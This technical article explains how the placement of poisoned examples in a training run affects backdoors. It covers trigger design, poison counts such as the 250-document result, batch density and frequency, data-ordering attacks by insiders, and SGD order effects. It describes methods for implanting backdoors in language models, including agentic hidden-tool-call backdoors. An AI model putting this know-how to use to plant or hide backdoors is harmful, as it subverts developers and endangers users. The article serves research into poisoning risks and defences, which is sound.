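# When and where poisoned examples appear in a training run, and how that affects backdoors

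## What a backdoor is and how a training run orders its data

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The model works normally on every other input, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning the training data, which means adding altered or specially written examples to it. Most research has focused on how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. But a model processes its training data in some order, so the same poisoned examples can arrive near the beginning of the run or near the end, and close together or spread out. This can change both how easily the model learns the backdoor and how long the backdoor lasts.

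### Triggers, poisoned examples and three measures

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the standard example of a backdoor, a classifier of US street signs that classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it carried a special sticker. The sticker is the trigger, and a poisoned example is a photograph of a stop sign with the sticker on it and the wrong label attached. The classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean photographs, so a customer who tested it on held-out images would have had no reason to reject it.

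*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses a convenient language-model backdoor in its smaller experiments. The researchers took ordinary documents, inserted a three-word pseudo-Latin phrase at a random point, and replaced the next 300 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) with a German translation. A model that trains on enough of these documents switches to German after the phrase. An attacker would have no reason to use this backdoor, but it is easy to measure at any point in training, unlike an attack on a finished assistant's refusals.

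They scored the backdoor with three measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. If a tester adds the trigger phrase to 200 English prompts and the model switches to German on 180, the ASR is 90%. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs with no trigger on which the model behaves normally. If it stays in English on 198 of the 200 plain prompts, clean accuracy is 99%. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. If the tester changes one word of the phrase and the model stays in English on 170 of the 200 prompts, near-trigger accuracy is 85%. When Souly and colleagues trained a model on ten batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, near-trigger accuracy fell but clean accuracy did not change.

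*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) uses the term "clean data accuracy", and *Backdoor Learning* (2020) uses "benign accuracy". For an image classifier, both mean the share of test images without the trigger that the model classifies correctly.

An ASR can also mislead. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) reports an attack that failed completely and still scored 10%, because the attacker's target label was "bird" and a tenth of the images in the dataset were birds. The score also depends on the number of attempts. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts a prompt as a success if the model misbehaves in at least one of 32 attempts, because an attacker with many chances needs only one success. But a model that misbehaves on 5% of independent attempts would then score about 81%.

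### Batches, steps, epochs and the learning rate

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are just a long list of numbers. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The trainer does not compute the loss over the whole dataset before each adjustment, because that would take far too long. Instead the training program takes a batch of $B$ examples, averages their losses, works out in which direction the weights should move to lower that average (the gradient), and moves them a little. In symbols, with $\theta_k$ for the weights before step $k$ and $L_i$ for the loss on example $i$:

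$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla \hat{L}_k(\theta_k), \qquad \hat{L}_k(\theta) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch } k} L_i(\theta)$$

Each such update is called a step, and the method is called stochastic gradient descent. The optimizers that large models use, such as Adam, build on it. A single poisoned example in a batch of 1,024 supplies one of the 1,024 gradients in the average. The program computes each gradient at the current weights, which depend on all the earlier steps, so the same example can have a different effect at a different point in training.

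The factor $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Trainers rarely hold it constant over a long run. Much of the work on poison timing uses Pythia, a family of open language models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released in *Pythia* with intermediate snapshots and the exact data order. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) describes Pythia's schedule, in which the learning rate climbs for the first 1,430 of 143,000 steps, then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. On that schedule, the rate works out to roughly 88% of the peak at step 35,000 and almost exactly 10% at step 142,000. The update from a poisoned batch at step 142,000 is therefore scaled by a learning rate about nine times smaller than at step 35,000.

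That is a large difference for an attacker. In one set of fine-tuning runs on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% ASR at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest. Anyone who compares early with late poison has to decide whether to hold the learning rate fixed or let the schedule run, and these are different experiments. (They did both.)

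One full pass through the training data is an epoch. The theory of stochastic gradient descent assumes that each batch is a random draw from the data, and training runs usually approximate this by shuffling. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) points out that hardly anyone checks or enforces that randomness in practice. Shuffling is also optional. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), the "random" condition is one shuffle of a large text collection called the Pile, and the other conditions sort the same text by vocabulary scores. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) describes runs on 360.5 billion tokens of web text without shuffling. Every run reads the corpus straight through from the beginning, so a document's position in the files determines the step at which the model trains on it.

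How often a model trains on a poisoned example depends on the kind of model. Shumailov and colleagues trained their image classifiers for 100 epochs on one standard set of small photographs and 200 on another. The model trains on each poisoned image in such a run at least 100 times, and because trainers normally reshuffle the data for each epoch, the image appears throughout the run rather than at one point. Language models train on most of their pretraining text only once. Pretraining is the first, long stage on general text, and post-training is the later tuning that makes the model an assistant or agent. Hu and colleagues pretrained on 100 billion tokens in a single epoch, and *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026) uses one epoch for pretraining but three for fine-tuning on mathematics and code.

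Training runs usually make a single pass over their data, but there are exceptions. The standard Pythia models saw about 300 billion tokens of the 334-billion-token Pile, which is less than one epoch. The Pythia models trained on a 207-billion-token version without near-duplicates made about one and a half passes, and *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) places the second, partial pass in the last 48,000 steps. Repetition on this scale does not seem to hurt. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that a few epochs are benign and that the loss stops improving only after many. As web text runs short, more poisoned documents may appear twice in a run.

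### Count, density, frequency and position

A poisoning rate, such as 0.1% of the data, leaves most of the arrangement of poison in a training run unspecified. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples the model has seen so far, counting repeats. In a single-pass run, it equals the number of distinct poisoned documents seen so far, but by the end of a 100-epoch image run, 100 distinct poisoned images give a count of 10,000. Poison density is the share of a single batch that is poisoned. Poisoned-batch frequency is how often a batch contains any poison, for example every step or every fifth step. Position is the point in the run at which the poison appears.

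The first three are tied together by arithmetic. If an attack lasts $S$ steps, with batch size $B$, density $d$ and frequency $f$ (1 for every step, 1/5 for every fifth), the count at the end of it is

$$N = B \cdot d \cdot f \cdot S$$

and the poisoning rate during the attack is $d \cdot f$. Different arrangements can share a rate. Souly and colleagues, with batches of 1,024 sequences, tried densities of 10%, 25% and 50% and put poison in every batch, every second batch or every fifth. A density of 10% in every batch and a density of 50% in every fifth batch are both "10% poison", and after 100 steps either one has shown the model about 10,240 poisoned sequences. The first spreads them over 100 weight updates and the second over 20. (Their best-known result, that about 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried, is a claim about the count.)

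The table uses an invented run of 1,000 steps with 100 examples per batch. Each row contains exactly 100 poisoned examples among 100,000.

| Arrangement | Density of a poisoned batch | Frequency | Position | Updates with poison in them | Clean steps afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 1% | every 10th step | steps 10 to 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Early | 1% | every step | steps 1 to 100 | 100 | 900 |
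| Late | 1% | every step | steps 901 to 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Packed | 25% | every 5th step | steps 500 to 515 | 4 | 485 |

A random shuffle gives an order close to the first row but less regular. With these numbers, about five pairs of poisoned examples would land in the same batch by chance. The early and late rows differ only in position. The packed row differs from each of the others in several ways at once, and quite a few published comparisons have the same problem.

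Clean examples in a poisoned batch can help the attack as well as dilute it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put 20 backdoor images into each batch of 64 and filled the rest with normal ones, so that the model would learn to tell the two apart and keep its accuracy on the main task. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that a student model fine-tuned on a few thousand number sequences from a teacher that answers in German kept answering in English. When the same sequences were mixed with clean ones, the student answered in German if the prompt contained the name "Michael", which marked the poisoned examples, and in English otherwise. So a higher proportion of poison does not always make the attack stronger.

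Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's place in Pythia's data order did not affect the chance that the finished model could recite it. But they tested word-for-word recitation of ordinary text, and a backdoor is a rule that has to carry over to inputs the model has never seen. There is no strong reason to assume that position is also unimportant for backdoors.

### Learning a backdoor and keeping it

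During implantation, the model learns the backdoor from poisoned examples. Persistence is how much of the backdoor remains after further training without poison. An ASR measured at the last poisoned step reflects implantation, and persistence can only be measured by continuing to train without poison and testing again.

Researchers in federated learning, where many devices train one shared model, measure how backdoors fade after poisoning stops. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) tracks accuracy on the backdoor after the first attack and again after the last. *Chameleon* (2023) measures a backdoor's "lifespan", the number of rounds after poisoning ends during which its accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. In *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025), the malicious devices attack for a fixed number of rounds and then behave honestly, so that the decay is visible. For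 language models, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) includes runs on clean text alone to measure how much of a backdoor fades without deliberate removal.

Timing that helps implant a backdoor can make it less likely to last, and vice versa. When the learning rate falls over a run, poison at the start gets large updates, which should help implantation, but the rest of the training can then remove the backdoor. Poison at the very end has no later training to undo it, but it gets only small updates. Souly and colleagues ran into both problems when they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a learning rate that fell linearly towards zero. By the end of training, backdoors from poison grouped at the start had mostly stopped working, and poison grouped at the end had barely implanted one. The density and frequency of poison can also affect implantation and persistence differently.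 In their Pythia experiments, backdoors from several arrangements all reached an ASR near 100%, then decayed at different speeds during clean training. With only three arrangements to compare, they declined to say which features make a backdoor last, and that seems right.

This makes a single end-of-run ASR hard to interpret. If early poison gives an ASR of 5%, the model may never have learned the backdoor, or may have learned it perfectly and then lost it. The backdoor can also still be there when the ASR is low. Hu and colleagues measured a low ASR straight after pretraining, and it rose only when clean fine-tuning taught the models the chat format used in the test prompts.

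### Who decides where the poison goes

An attacker who posts text on the web has almost no control over when a training run reads it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that such an attacker can be surprisingly precise about getting content into a dataset. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and by buying expired domains on those lists an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large image collections for 60 US dollars. Others are periodic snapshots, such as Wikipedia's. The snapshot procedure visits articles in a predictable sequence, so an attacker can time a malicious edit to the minute and have it saved before a moderator reverts it. But this timing only affects how the data is collected. Whoever trains the model later decides in what order to read it, usually by shuffling. Hu and colleagues accordingly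 assume only that their poison enters the corpus "at random positions".

The poster influences how many poisoned examples enter the run, and random placement determines which batches they land in. At the highest rate Hu and colleagues tested, 0.1% of tokens, a batch the size of Pythia's would contain on average about one sequence's worth of poison. At their lowest rate, 0.0005%, one sequence's worth would appear roughly every 195 steps. This attacker cannot produce batches that are 25% or 50% poison. A contractor who writes fine-tuning examples is in much the same position if the developer shuffles them.

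A participant in federated learning has more control. In each round a central server sends the current model to a random subset of the participants. Each trains it on private data and returns an update, and the server averages the updates. A malicious participant cannot choose when the server picks it, but once picked it can either attack or behave normally and wait for a later round. It also sets the density of poisoned examples, the learning rate and the number of passes in its local training, and can scale up the update it sends back. The wait between turns can be long. In the word-prediction task of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the server drew 100 of 83,293 participants per round, so any one of them would get a turn about once in 830 rounds. Several later studies assume that the attacker participates more often. *Chameleon* allows it one corrupted device in every round for as long as the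 attack lasts, and *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* tests both that setting and random selection of the malicious devices. Results obtained with an attacker in every round are not interchangeable with results obtained under random selection.

Someone inside the data pipeline can choose the order of the training data, and so the density, frequency and position of any poison. Shumailov and colleagues list where such a person or their code might be: the operating system that handles file requests, the disk, the random-sampling software, the distributed storage manager, or the part of the training pipeline that fetches data ahead of time. For large models, different organisations may run these components. An insider may not need poison at all, since a data-ordering attack changes which examples the model gets and when, but leaves the examples themselves unaltered. Shumailov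 and colleagues describe their assumptions as among the strongest in the literature. Only the dishonest contractor in Gu and colleagues has a stronger position, because the contractor trains the whole model for the customer and could write the weights by hand.

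## Why the order of examples changes the trained model

The order of examples changes the trained model because the training program computes each gradient at the current weights, which depend on the examples it has already processed. If it computed every gradient at the starting weights, it could add up the updates in any order and get the same model.

### Two steps in both orders

Take a run that starts at weights $\theta_1$ and trains on batch 1 and then batch 2, using plain stochastic gradient descent. The first step gives

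$$\theta_2 = \theta_1 - \eta\,\nabla \hat{L}_1(\theta_1)$$

The second step needs the gradient of batch 2's loss at $\theta_2$, not at $\theta_1$. For a small step, that gradient is roughly its value at $\theta_1$ plus a correction for the distance moved:

$$\nabla \hat{L}_2(\theta_2) \approx \nabla \hat{L}_2(\theta_1) - \eta\,\nabla^2 \hat{L}_2(\theta_1)\,\nabla \hat{L}_1(\theta_1)$$

The symbol $\nabla^2$ stands for the second derivative, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. (For a model with many weights it is a matrix, the Hessian.) Substituting this into the second step, with every derivative now at $\theta_1$, gives

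$$\theta_3 \approx \theta_1 - \eta\,(\nabla \hat{L}_1 + \nabla \hat{L}_2) + \eta^2\,\nabla^2 \hat{L}_2\,\nabla \hat{L}_1$$

The two orders give the same $\eta$ term but different $\eta^2$ terms. If the run trains on batch 2 first, the $\eta^2$ term contains $\nabla^2 \hat{L}_1 \nabla \hat{L}_2$ instead of $\nabla^2 \hat{L}_2 \nabla \hat{L}_1$, so the parameters of the two runs differ by $\eta^2(\nabla^2 \hat{L}_2 \nabla \hat{L}_1 - \nabla^2 \hat{L}_1 \nabla \hat{L}_2)$. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) states this as a lemma. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) tested it on small image classifiers and found that the measured difference was 0.99 to 1.00 times the predicted one for learning rates up to 0.01.

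The effect appears in a model with a single weight $w$ that starts at 0 and is trained with a learning rate of 0.1. Batch 1 has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, with gradient $w - 1$ and a minimum at $w = 1$. Batch 2 has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w+1)^2$, with gradient $w + 1$ and a minimum at $w = -1$. If batch 1 goes first, its gradient at 0 is $-1$, so $w$ moves to 0.1. Batch 2's gradient there is 1.1, so the next step subtracts 0.11 and $w$ ends at $-0.01$. If batch 2 goes first, $w$ moves to $-0.1$ and then ends at $+0.01$. When batch 1 goes first, the formula also gives $-0.01$, because the two gradients at 0 cancel and leave $0.1^2 \times 1 \times (-1)$.

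The last batch affects the final weight more because the first step moves the weight away from the last batch's target, which makes the last batch's gradient larger. In this model, each step multiplies the weight by 0.9 and adds 0.1 times the batch's target. Batch 1 contributes 0.1, which the second step shrinks to 0.09, while batch 2 contributes $-0.1$, which no later step shrinks.

### How fast an early step fades

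If the run continues, each further step multiplies what is left of batch 1's contribution by 0.9. After 10 more steps 35% of it remains, and after 22 less than 10%. This is the simplest form of forgetting, and it happens even if the later batches don't contradict batch 1, because they only have to pull the same weight towards some target of their own.

The learning rate controls both how fast old contributions fade and how much each new step adds. At a rate of 0.01, each step multiplies old contributions by 0.99, so they fade about ten times more slowly than at a rate of 0.1, but each new step also adds a tenth as much. If the rate falls as $1/k$, where $k$ is the step number, these effects cancel exactly, so the weight is always the plain average of the targets so far and order makes no difference. Other schedules give some positions more influence. If the rate starts at 0.1 and falls linearly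 to zero over 100 steps, step 68 has the most influence on the final weight, because the contributions of the first steps fade and the last steps barely move the weight. This roughly matches what Souly and colleagues saw in their Llama fine-tuning runs, where poison at either end of training worked poorly.

### Longer runs, and where the formula fails

For a run of $N$ batches, Shumailov and colleagues use the same expansion with one order-dependent term for each pair of batches. Write $g_j$ for the gradient of batch $j$'s loss at the starting weights, and $H_j$ for the second derivative of that loss at the same point. Then

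$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta\,(g_1 + \dots + g_N) + \eta^2 \sum_{k<j} H_j\,g_k$$

The last sum runs over every pair in which batch $k$ comes before batch $j$. Their data-ordering attacks target this sum. *A Unified Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Data Permutations* (2025) gives the expansion for any permutation of the batches, so the order does not have to be random.

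The formula comes from *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021). Its main limit is that the error grows with $N^3\eta^3$, so the number of steps $N$ times the learning rate $\eta$ has to be small. Smith and colleagues call this "an extreme approximation". In one of Shumailov and colleagues' set-ups, with 50,000 images, a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.1, that product is about 156 for a single epoch.

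In the one-weight model, the influence of an early step after $n$ later ones is $0.9^n$ of its original size. The expansion replaces this with $1 - 0.1n$, which is a poor approximation when $n$ is large.

| Later steps | True share of the early step left | Share according to the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.12 | −1.00 |

By 20 steps, the expansion gives the wrong sign for the early batch's effect on the weight. The order term can still be a rough guide over longer stretches. Kwapong trained classifiers on an old task and then for several hundred steps on a new one, and measured the size of the order term during the first 20 of those steps. When the network had learned the old task well, this size correlated fairly well with the eventual order gap across runs (rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.83). When the network had only half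 learned the old task, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.29.

The derivation also assumes an optimizer with no memory, and large models are rarely trained with one. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists three ways a run carries its history forward: the optimizer's state, the data order, and the path the weights have taken. Momentum, which Adam also uses, moves the weights along a running average of past gradients. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, shows that momentum generally makes the order effect proportional to $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$, which makes the effect much larger when the learning rate is small.

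Momentum can temporarily give the earlier batch more influence than the later one. Suppose the one-weight model uses a running average of gradients that starts at zero and keeps 90% of its old value at each step. Batch 1 followed by batch 2 now ends at $+0.0089$, because after two steps the optimizer has applied 19% of batch 1's gradient and only 10% of batch 2's. If the following batches have zero gradient, the running average decays to zero and $w$ settles at $-0.001$, so the last batch again has more influence, by a smaller margin. For AdamW, a common variant of Adam, Sweeney calculates that over a window of 16 steps the weight on a gradient falls from 0.815 at the first step to 0.100 at the last. A poisoned batch in the last step of such a run would therefore have only about a tenth of its gradient applied, not counting any reduction in the learning rate.

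### Why a large network can keep a rare trigger

In the one-weight model, every batch updates the same weight, so the change made by any one batch soon fades. The factor of 0.9 is $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature of the later batch's loss along the direction in which the early batch moved the weights. In the example, $\lambda$ was 1. If $\lambda$ is 0, the factor is 1 and the early change lasts indefinitely. Order has no effect in a model with two weights where batch 1's loss depends only on the first weight and batch 2's only on the second.

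A backdoor with a rare trigger is closer to this second case. Ordinary text does not contain the trigger, so the model's behaviour after the trigger has little effect on its loss on ordinary text, and clean batches produce little gradient against the backdoor. Clean batches can still disturb the backdoor because the same weights take part in many behaviours. The size of the effect depends on how much the weights behind the backdoor overlap with those behind other behaviours.

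*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) links forgetting to the overlap between old and new tasks. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) finds that, in linear regression with more parameters than data, forgetting is less severe when tasks are nearly unrelated. In Kwapong's experiments with image classifiers, accuracy on the old task fell by an average of 35 percentage points (in one run, from 99% to about 16%) when successive handwritten-digit tasks shared the same two outputs. It fell by an average of 1.3 points when each task had its own outputs.

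Larger models also retain more of a rare task between exposures. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then showed it to the network in a single batch. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept more of it and built on it. They argue that a network with spare capacity learns the common tasks so well that those tasks stop producing much gradient, and so stop overwriting the rare one. They also pretrained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with new tasks mixed in. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex, and gradients from different tasks interfered less in those models. This is good evidence that a large model can accumulate a rare behaviour from scattered examples. It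 is weaker evidence that a backdoor would survive after the poison stops, because the rare task kept reappearing in training.

A behaviour can also disappear from the model's outputs without disappearing from its weights. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained small transformers on made-up biographies and then fine-tuned them only on new people. In one setup, recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered although the model never saw those facts again, and then eroded slowly. In their simplified model, learning a new fact moves the network's internal representation of each old one in proportion to how similar the two inputs are. The features that all inputs share shift every old representation in the same direction, which hides the old facts without destroying them. This shift shrinks once the network has learned the new facts. The shifts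 caused by differences between inputs accumulate more slowly and do lasting damage. If backdoors behave like these facts, which Palit and colleagues did not test, a low ASR soon after clean training begins could be temporary.

### What random shuffling guarantees

If every batch is equally likely to come next, the average of the possible batch gradients equals the gradient over the whole dataset, so each batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of it. But as Shumailov and colleagues point out, the gradient of any one batch can be very far from that average. In the one-weight model at $w = 0$, the gradient over both batches together is 0, but the two batch gradients are $-1$ and $+1$.

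The average result over all orders may not match any single run. In the one-weight model, the two possible orders end at $-0.01$ and $+0.01$, so the average is 0, but no run ends there. Smith and colleagues derive a simple description of where one epoch of training ends on average over all shuffles, and stress that it does not describe any individual run. They also show how to cancel the leading effect of example order by running a second epoch in the reverse order of the first. In the one-weight model, the sequence 1, 2, 2, 1 ends at 0.0019, while 1, 2, 1, 2 ends at $-0.0181$.

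A shuffle gives every order the same probability, so it can still produce the order an attacker would have chosen. The more poisoned examples there are, the less likely they are to all land in the same part of the run. With four in a single pass, the chance that they all land in the same half is one in eight. With 250, that chance is negligible, but the distance from the last poisoned example to the end of training still varies from run to run.

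The remaining variation is large enough to mislead researchers. Sweeney fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 different shuffles of each. Comparing one shuffle of each mixture reversed the sign of the difference between them 16.5% of the time at the lowest of three learning rates and 43.7% at the highest. The differences were tiny, but so are some that researchers try to detect when studying poison timing.

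### Path dependence

In the one-weight model, every difference between two orders eventually fades if both runs go on to train on the same data. Neural network losses are more complicated and have many separate valleys. Suppose that after the two batches, both runs train on the loss $\frac{1}{4}(w^2-1)^2$, which has minima at $w = 1$ and $w = -1$ and a hump between them at 0. The run at $+0.01$ moves towards 1 and the run at $-0.01$ moves towards $-1$. After about sixty steps they are almost 2 apart, although both have trained on the same examples.

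The effect of example order on the trained model is a form of path dependence. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, defines this as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. Training could be highly path dependent if features learned early remove the gradient that would have built alternatives, or if several distinct solutions are each stable under small changes. It could be only slightly path dependent if late reorganisations wipe out early structure, or if training can move easily between most solutions. The essay does not argue for either view. For backdoors, path dependence means that examples at one point in a run could make a later trigger easier or harder for the model to learn, even if those examples have no visible effect themselves.

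*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports an extreme case. Networks trained on 0.3% of the possible problems in a modular-arithmetic task, in the same order every epoch, reached 99.5% test accuracy within 487 epochs for one order and 659 for another. A network trained on the same examples, reshuffled each epoch, was at 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. One of the two fixed orders was random. Reusing an order lets its effects add up. In the one-weight model, repeating batch 1 then batch 2 indefinitely makes the end-of-epoch weight settle near $-0.053$, about five times the effect of a single pass. LeDoux's result comes from a single-author preprint on one artificial task, and language models do not make hundreds of passes over their pretraining data, so it is probably weak evidence of how strong order effects are in pretraining.

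*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) found that early data can make later data harder to learn. Small image classifiers were trained first on pictures with random labels, then for four times as long on pictures with mostly correct labels. Narrow networks ended up worse than networks that had started with correct labels, even though they had largely stopped reproducing the random labels by then. The gap almost vanished in wide networks. Language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters showed a similar handicap on English after spending the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. But the comparison models trained on English in both halves, so the handicap may partly reflect the amount of English seen rather than the order of the data. Including a small sample of the English text in 30% of the updates throughout the run narrowed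 the gap. By analogy, a few poisoned batches early in a run might prepare a model to learn the same backdoor from later poison, but the paper did not study backdoors.

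## How densely poisoned examples are packed into batches

Most evidence on how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs comes from training runs that scatter them at random. In those runs, the number of poisoned examples predicts the backdoor's success well, and the amount of clean data barely matters. But when batches are very dense with poison, a backdoor seems to need more poisoned examples, and in some fine-tuning experiments, poisoned examples have almost no effect without clean examples alongside them.

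### Random placement in 72 pretraining runs

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 language models to find out whether larger models need more poison. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for matching the amount of text to the size of a model, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and corpus size, they ran training with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, using three random seeds for each number of documents.

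The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger string. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. Like the German-switching backdoor, this backdoor is easy to measure during pretraining.

They measured success with perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives the $n$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the perplexity is

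$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Each model continued 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger, and the score was the difference in perplexity between the two sets of continuations. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a pick from 50 equally likely options. An attack counted as a success if the score was above 50, at which point the text was noticeably degraded.

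The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the difference ended above 200 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter model.

Success also tracked the number of poisoned documents the model had trained on so far. Halfway through training, the 13-billion-parameter model has trained on about as many poisoned documents as the 600-million-parameter model, but on more than 20 times as much clean text. Their backdoors still appeared at similar stages of training, most consistently in the runs with 500 poisoned documents. However, larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might hide a weakening effect of the extra clean text. The runs on half and double the usual amount of text avoid this problem because the model size stays fixed, but they vary the clean text only by a factor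 of four.

The figure of 250 documents is specific to this backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times on a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue hidden tool calls, and counted a run as a success if the ASR reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. The count still mattered more than the share, since 750 examples were the minimum even when they made up 49% of the data. The agentic backdoors of Hu and colleagues seem to need far more poisoned data. At their lowest poisoning rate, the 100-billion-token corpus contained about 500,000 poisoned tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. After post-training, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts at that rate and at one 20 times higher, although they ran only one seed.

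The choice of poisoned examples also affects the attack success rate (ASR). *Pick Your Poison* (2026) drew different sets of poisoned examples from the same pool while holding the model, clean data, trigger, target behaviour and poison count fixed. The ASR ranged from 3% to 80%. A comparison of two arrangements of poison therefore needs to use the same poisoned examples in both, or the difference in ASR may mostly come from which examples were drawn.

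### How often poison shares a batch by chance

The 72 runs provide little evidence about density, because random placement gives nearly every poisoned document a batch of its own. Suppose 250 poisoned documents fall at random among the 143,000 batches of a run as long as Pythia's. They form $250 \times 249 / 2 = 31{,}125$ pairs, and each pair shares a batch with probability $1/143{,}000$, so the expected number of pairs sharing a batch is about 0.22. In roughly four runs out of five, no two poisoned documents share a batch. The average gap between them is 572 steps. About one run in 8,000 would have a batch with three of them.

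With 1,024 sequences per batch, each of those poisoned batches has a density of about 0.1%.

Some image researchers fix the density of poisoned images in each batch. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) compares image backdoors, including three attacks that poison each batch separately. At a 5% rate and 100 images per batch, every batch contains exactly five poisoned images, whereas random shuffling would usually give between one and nine. When the rate is too low to give one poisoned image per batch, the training code puts one in some batches and none in the rest.

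### Packing poison into Pythia's batches

To study density and frequency directly, Souly and colleagues used the German-switching backdoor and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They loaded the model and optimizer state saved at step 71,000, about halfway through pretraining, and resumed training with poison added. This takes much less compute than a full pretraining run. In the main test, they trained for 100 steps with each combination of their three densities and three frequencies. Depending on the density, a poisoned batch contained about 102, 256 or 512 poisoned sequences.

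At a given density, a model needed about the same number of poisoned sequences to learn the backdoor whether the poisoned batches came one after another or with four clean batches in between. The sparser schedules took more steps only because the poisoned sequences arrived more slowly.

With denser batches, models needed more poisoned sequences to learn the backdoor but only slightly fewer steps. If only the number of poisoned sequences mattered, a run at 50% density would need a fifth as many steps as a run at 10%, since each step contains five times as many poisoned sequences. If only the number of poisoned steps mattered, the two runs would need the same number of steps. The observed result is closer to the second case.

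The paper's introduction nevertheless says that density and frequency both have "minimal impact on attack success". That is fair for frequency but understates the effect of density. The defence is that density mattered only when each batch contained many poisoned sequences, which realistic attacks would not manage. In a longer test of 300 steps, the researchers varied the overall poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, or from about 300 to 15,000 poisoned sequences. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned sequences the model had seen. That count is therefore a good guide to success when shuffling scatters an attacker's documents. It is a worse guide for an insider who can build dense batches, because it might lead them to assume that packing more poison into each step speeds up the attack in proportion.

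### The successive-steps hypothesis

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of "sequential gradient steps" on poisoned data before it learns the backdoor. Denser batches use up the poisoned data in fewer steps. The table shows how many steps it takes to use up 1,024 poisoned sequences when each batch has 1,024 sequences.

| Density of a poisoned batch | Poisoned sequences per batch | Updates with poison in them | Steps taken if every fifth batch has poison |
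|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| 10% | 102 | about 10 | about 50 |
| 25% | 256 | 4 | 20 |
| 50% | 512 | 2 | 10 |

The poisoned steps probably don't have to follow each other directly, as the word "sequential" might suggest. In the frequency test, poison in every fifth batch worked as well per poisoned sequence as poison in every batch. It is more plausible that the number of updates containing poison matters, whether or not clean updates separate them. Nobody seems to have tried gaps of hundreds of steps at these densities, so this conclusion is secure only for short gaps.

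It is less obvious why extra updates should help. All the gradients in a batch use the same weights, so 512 similar poisoned sequences produce 512 similar gradients, and the model can't adjust between them. But this makes almost no difference under plain stochastic gradient descent. Suppose the one-weight model has a learning rate of 0.1, and poisoned examples pull the weight from 0 towards 1 while clean examples don't change it. Ten steps at 10% density bring the weight to 0.096, and two steps at 50% bring it slightly further, to 0.098.

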